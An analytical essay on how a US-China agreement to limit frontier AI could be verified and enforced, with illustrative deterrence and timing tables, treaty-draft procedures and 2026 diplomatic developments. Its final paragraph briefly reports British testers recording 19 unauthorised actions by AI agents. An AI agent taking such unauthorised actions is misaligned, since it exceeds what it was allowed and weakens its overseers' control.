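Daley begins with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections offered reassurance, but they could also be used for spying. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

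Daley expects a similar conflict over AI, made worse by a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors may see. The restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can detect more violations from the same data, but it can also extract more secrets. Harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can reduce the range of terms both sides would accept.

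The worked example from the theory of deterrence shows that a better monitor can make an agreement possible if it doesn't raise the exposure cost too much. In the original example, a monitor that only reports detects 80% of violations and raises false alarms 30% of the time, and it can support an agreement only if the exposure cost is no more than 2.25. If a better monitor detects 90% of violations and raises false alarms 20% of the time, that limit rises to 3.78. Suppose the exposure cost is 3 with the original monitor, which is too high for an agreement. The better monitor makes one possible only if it adds less than 0.78 to that cost.

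Daley's claim therefore holds for some improvements but not others. A tap that lets foreign analysts read the traffic inside a laboratory's cluster would probably fail this test. Limits on the connections between chips might pass it, because inspectors would not have to see any code. The low-resolution X-rays used under the INF Treaty did pass it.

A harder problem is that the harm from exposure can grow after the agreement is signed. Data that reveal little today may reveal much more to the AI systems of 2030, so a cautious government will judge a monitor by the most damaging information its data might eventually reveal. Daley proposes *filterability*, which means that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six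 narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this can be done across a whole agreement between rival states. Such safeguards also cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the reports with what they already know.

Technical progress also cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Their work suggests that better monitoring can help governments agree, which counts against a strong version of Daley's claim. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and one of the main objections was that other countries might still be able to test in secret.

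AI negotiators could face the same objection with less time to answer it. Daley points out that a monitor that discovers a training run after the model is finished and copied provides information but no warning. He wants specialists from governments and companies to begin short rounds of testing before negotiating positions harden, perhaps in parallel national exercises at first. They would measure how quickly a system detects an undeclared run, how often it raises a false alarm and what else it reveals. Each government could then weigh the warning it would gain against the information it would actually expose, instead of bargaining from its worst guess about that exposure.

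## Who could enforce an AI agreement between powerful states

Each government would learn from Daley's trials how soon a monitor could warn it of a secret training run, but it would still have to decide how to respond. In most of the historical cases, somebody much stronger than the inspected party could respond to a violation. NATO could bomb Yugoslavia, and the Security Council could stop Iraq from selling oil. But an AI agreement that slowed the leading developers would bind the United States and China, and no other state or alliance is strong enough to guarantee that both comply. Each can also veto any Security Council penalty.

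Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that neither side could remotely halt the other's AI development, and concludes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with countries without it, which is uncertain. A government that expected superintelligence to end its need for trading partners would have less reason to protect its reputation with them.

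The two governments would have much more power over everyone else if they acted together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to restrain both the two governments and everyone else. MIRI expects that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not restrict anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They would therefore have to restrain each other first and then everyone else.

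### What each power could do to the other

The simplest response to a violation is to resume one's own development. Technical work on verification often assumes some such response. Aarne and Petrie, for instance, concentrate on detecting attacks on their proposed chips and assume that retaliation can deter such attacks. A government can decide to resume in a day, but restarting takes longer if it has let its computing capacity decline. According to Finke, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and the fastest build-out of a frontier facility so far took about four months.

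If a government signed because it thought a race might end in catastrophe, resuming would also put it in danger, so the other side may doubt its threat to race. A threat of a limited response, such as one training run of the same size as the violation, would be more believable.

The end of the INF Treaty shows how slow this remedy can be. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. By then Russia had deployed the missile, which it said was within the treaty's limits.

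The United States could also cut off chips or cloud computing, but it has already imposed much of this penalty. On 16 November 2026, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can buy under licence. Restrictions that apply whatever China does give it no reason to comply, but an offer to lift them in return for compliance could. Losing rented computing would hurt China at once, whereas if it couldn't buy new chips, it could keep using its old ones for a few years. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, as it did in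 2025.

Broad sanctions would hurt both the US and Chinese economies. They could also close the channel through which the two governments discuss AI, because their first AI dialogue took place within trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Another possibility is a club of certified states that trade chips only with one another. Exclusion could be a serious penalty for a smaller country, but it would do little to the United States or China, the club's founders, because a club that expelled either one would no longer control enough of the world's AI.

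The table gives a rough assessment of each response when one of the two powers uses it against the other.

| Response | Speed | Cost to the enforcer | Credibility | Effect on consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Days to a year, depending on spare capacity | Return of the danger it wanted to avoid | High if it can restart quickly | Suspends or ends the agreement |
| Cutting off chips or cloud services | Cloud at once, chips over years | Lost sales and retaliation | Limited, since many restrictions already apply | Encourages self-sufficiency, which is harder to monitor |
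| Sanctions | Months to years | High, because of mutual trade | Better for narrow sanctions than broad ones | May end talks as well as inspections |
| Exclusion from a club | Weeks to months | Probably the club itself | Low | Leaves the excluded side no reason to admit inspectors |
| Threatened sabotage | Possibly fast | Risk of war | Doubtful | May open sites beforehand, probably closes them afterwards |

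### Threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the two powers can already stop each other. They call this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief.

A state whose rival is close to superintelligence has a strong reason to disable the rival's project. If the rival loses control of the superintelligence, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues think the state could disable the project, because large data centres are hard to protect and burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. They argue that both governments can foresee this, so neither makes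 an open bid for superintelligence. They also argue that without the threat of force, states will break any treaty, because armed forces want the capabilities that a voluntary halt would forbid.

They also expect the threat to make inspection easier to obtain, because a government that can show its data centres are only serving ordinary customers is less likely to have them attacked. This fits what happened in Iraq and Syria, where governments admitted inspectors to avoid air strikes. But those governments had little ability to retaliate against the United States, whereas the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

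The threat would also make accepting inspections more dangerous, because inspectors' records could help an attacker choose targets, as Iran fears. The MIRI draft would increase this danger by giving both governments all the data the monitoring body collected, unfiltered. If an attack occurred, the victim would probably expel the inspectors.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea than most critiques. It accepts that mutual threats could slow both sides, and that deterrence would deserve particular attention if a catastrophe seemed close. But it argues that the threats could lead to military escalation, and that they would probably delay AI progress without permanently stopping it. If developers also learned to protect their projects against every kind of sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

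The nuclear comparison is also weak because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation comes after it, whereas a state that wanted to stop a superintelligence project would have to act before the project succeeded, based on its own estimate of the rival's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate. That would reduce misunderstandings, but a rival could then do everything short of what would trigger escalation. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a government might mistake an accident for an attack, or mistake an attack for an accident and not realize it was being penalized for continuing.

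### Three months to confirm, six months ahead

Withdrawal is the most usable of the five threats, but it comes after the violation. Suppose one government secretly finishes a model that violates the agreement. The other takes three months to confirm this, then ends its own restraint and needs six more months to build an equally good model. The violator is the only owner of such a model for nine months.

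Withdrawal cannot undo those months in the lead, but it ends the benefits of the agreement. If the violator looks five years ahead and counts every month equally, it loses 57 months of those benefits. Cheating is then worthwhile only if a month alone in the lead is worth more than about 6.3 months of the agreement (57 ÷ 9). The other rows of the table vary both assumptions, and all the figures are illustrative.

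| Months to confirm | Months needed to catch up | Months alone in front | Months of agreement lost | Cheating pays if a month in front is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 59 | 19.7 months of agreement |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 57 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 59 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 57 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 54 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 57 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 12 | 18 | 54 | 3.0 |

With a three-month delay and a six-month lead, withdrawal can still deter a government that wants a commercial advantage or a stronger position at the next negotiation, but not one that thinks holding the lead alone for nine months would decide the contest permanently. Withdrawal is also a weaker deterrent against leaders with short horizons. If they look only two years ahead, the threshold falls from 6.3 to 2.3.

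These figures make withdrawal look more effective than it is. They are correct only if the other side always discovers the violation, and they leave out anything the violator builds during the nine months, which could keep it ahead for longer. Faster research would also make each month more valuable. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier suggests that a six-month lead may soon matter much more than it used to.

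The injured side gains about as much from restarting a month sooner as from confirming the violation a month sooner. It can restart sooner by keeping chips, staff and power supplies ready, but the same preparations would help it cheat. The MIRI draft allows existing chips to stay in use under supervision because MIRI wants to preserve their safe uses. MIRI acknowledges that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might delay a violator by a decade or more, but this would slow the injured side's restart just as much.

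The threat to resume development is also much stronger when the United States makes it than when China does. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese models. If an agreement froze both countries at their current levels and China secretly made six months of progress, it would still be a month behind. If the United States secretly made the same progress, it would be 13 months ahead, and China's threat would be much weaker.

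In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. But a longer lead would reduce China's ability to punish an American violation, so China might have less reason to sign, or might demand stronger guarantees first.

### Disputes and withdrawal in the treaty drafts

Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for much of this procedure, allows ten days. If the accuser is not satisfied with the explanation, it can request a challenge inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. Inspectors could therefore arrive about a week after a complaint, although gathering the evidence for it might take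 months.

Under the MIRI draft, the Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China are its initial members, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The inspected government must also approve the inspectors, and it does not have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it. An AI treaty could similarly let inspections proceed unless both the United States and China objected, which would work like the snapback in Iran's 2015 nuclear deal.

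If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which can include military force. A government with credible evidence may also take such action on its own as a last resort. It would have to state publicly what it was trying to prevent and when it would stop.

MIRI's provision avoids the veto by leaving the most dangerous decision to the injured government. MIRI bases it on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one.

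*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a milder procedure, in which parties to a dispute consult and settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means. A state could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Finke recommends four months, because a non-member that acquired enough chips might build a frontier data centre in about that time. About 72% of the 86 international agreements he uses for comparison have longer notice periods.

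Long notice periods protect an agreement from sudden departures, but they would also delay a government's response to a violation. In the timing example, six months' notice would extend the violator's time alone in the lead from nine months to 15. General treaty law allows a party to suspend a treaty after a material breach, but the violator would probably deny any breach. Drafters could reduce the delay by letting a government match a confirmed violation immediately without leaving the treaty.

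Finke also recommends that the limits last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. He recognises that developers who expected no renewal could spend the final months preparing for rapid expansion. A firm end date would therefore weaken the agreement before it expired, as it does in repeated games.

### Enforcing the rules on everyone else

The United States and China would have far better tools against third countries than against each other. Under the MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. Members could go further and stop outsiders from renting chips or using models remotely. Exclusion would hurt most countries, since few can make advanced chips themselves. If the nearest outsider needed a couple of years to catch up, members could take three months to confirm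 a violation and still have plenty of time to respond.

The two powers would have to stay united, which the Security Council failed to do over Iraq in the late 1990s. One of them might quietly supply an ally, or use its vote to protect that ally, as Russia did for Syria. Other governments may also resent rules written by states that can block inspections of themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for the five recognised nuclear powers is a similar imbalance.

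Companies are easier to bind than states because each company is subject to a government. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the two countries could make a slowdown agreement work without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. A company could not refuse if its country's law required this access. But the auditors would still need both governments' continuing consent, and such broad access would expose many secrets.

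### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI (CISS, Tsinghua University, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). American think tanks disagreed about how ambitious it should be. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted a modest exchange of technical practices, without arms control or negotiation over export controls. The Center for American Progress urged the governments to discuss slowing AI development in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

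The first session was in September. The two sides then agreed to meet again in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the second session would be on 27 November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

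According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese account in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

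The presidents' understanding would be extremely difficult to monitor, because it falls in one of the areas where verification is least likely to work. Harack and colleagues, who are fairly optimistic about verification at data centres, judge that even after five years of serious effort, states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent.

American policy gives little reason to expect limits on AI development. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's term for AI. However, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also reports him saying that he and Xi both want regulations. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Bessent says there is "no turning back" and that American laboratories must keep their lead. A government that sees its lead as its best protection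 would gain little from an agreement that limited that lead.

The Security Council discussed AI and international security on 23 September, with a briefing by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Council can let other countries state their views, but it cannot enforce an agreement on either power.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor their models' behavior, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

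OpenAI wants to set its proposed limits on superintelligence partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI had paused its most advanced training in September without knowing whether its rivals were applying comparable standards, and governments would face the same uncertainty.

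OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories, as InfoCom also reports. He concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a limit based mainly on it could push companies towards those techniques. These weaknesses matter more for enforcement than for ordinary comparisons, because companies usually want their models to score well, but under a limit they would benefit if equally capable models scored badly.

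OpenAI cannot make its rivals accept such limits, but a government could. Anthropic seems to want the government to do more of this. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation on risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment.

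### What smaller states could supply

Smaller states cannot punish the United States or China by themselves, but they could supply people and places that both sides trust more than each other's. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia is well suited to this role. Australia has no frontier AI companies to protect and little use for a rival's secrets. It also has experience with monitoring, since it hosts 21 stations of the network that watches for nuclear tests, the third most of any country. Its 160 data centres could be used to test verification equipment.

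The article concedes that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Australian inspectors might therefore work better in a team with colleagues from countries closer to China.

The nuclear test ban treaty shows that a smaller state can keep a great power from blocking a text but can't make that power accept the obligations. In 1996, after a single state had blocked the text in negotiations that required consensus, Australia took it directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. The treaty has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

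A smaller state could also host the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues discuss, where both sides could check sensitive computations on equipment each had inspected. The arrangement would then depend on the consent of a third government, which could close the centre under pressure from either power, much as Egypt sent away the UN force in 1967.

The countries that control chip production have more direct leverage, because they could make continued supplies conditional on compliance. The industry depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan and on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. Cutting off supplies would affect future chips much more than existing ones. Most of the suppliers are also in places that depend on American protection, so their governments would probably find it easier to cut off China than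 the United States, which would make the agreement even more lopsided.

Smaller states could also shelter people who report violations. The MIRI draft would require members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. An engineer who exposed a secret American or Chinese project might feel safer in a third country than in the rival country.

### Monitoring as a warning

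Monitoring could be worthwhile even if nobody punished violations. In the timing example, suppose that without a monitor the other government would discover the secret model only after a year, perhaps when the violator used it. The violator would then be alone in front for 18 months instead of nine. The monitor would halve that lead by letting the other government restart sooner, and that government could also use the extra time to strengthen its defences.

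Monitoring is also useful when it confirms compliance. If each government can see that the other is using its largest clusters as declared, neither has to assume the worst and race. Talks provide a little of this information even without inspectors. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials expect AI safety talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

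A false warning could do harm, however, if it led a government to resume training at full speed. Governments should therefore ask questions about an alert before responding to it, and the MIRI draft's 36-hour deadline for acknowledging a complaint would be fast enough for that. The planned incident channel between the United States and China could serve the same purpose. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements in mid-November did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments also have to decide what is serious enough to report. In August, for example, British testers reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents. Dong notes that these caused no known harm but showed how hard such systems are to control.
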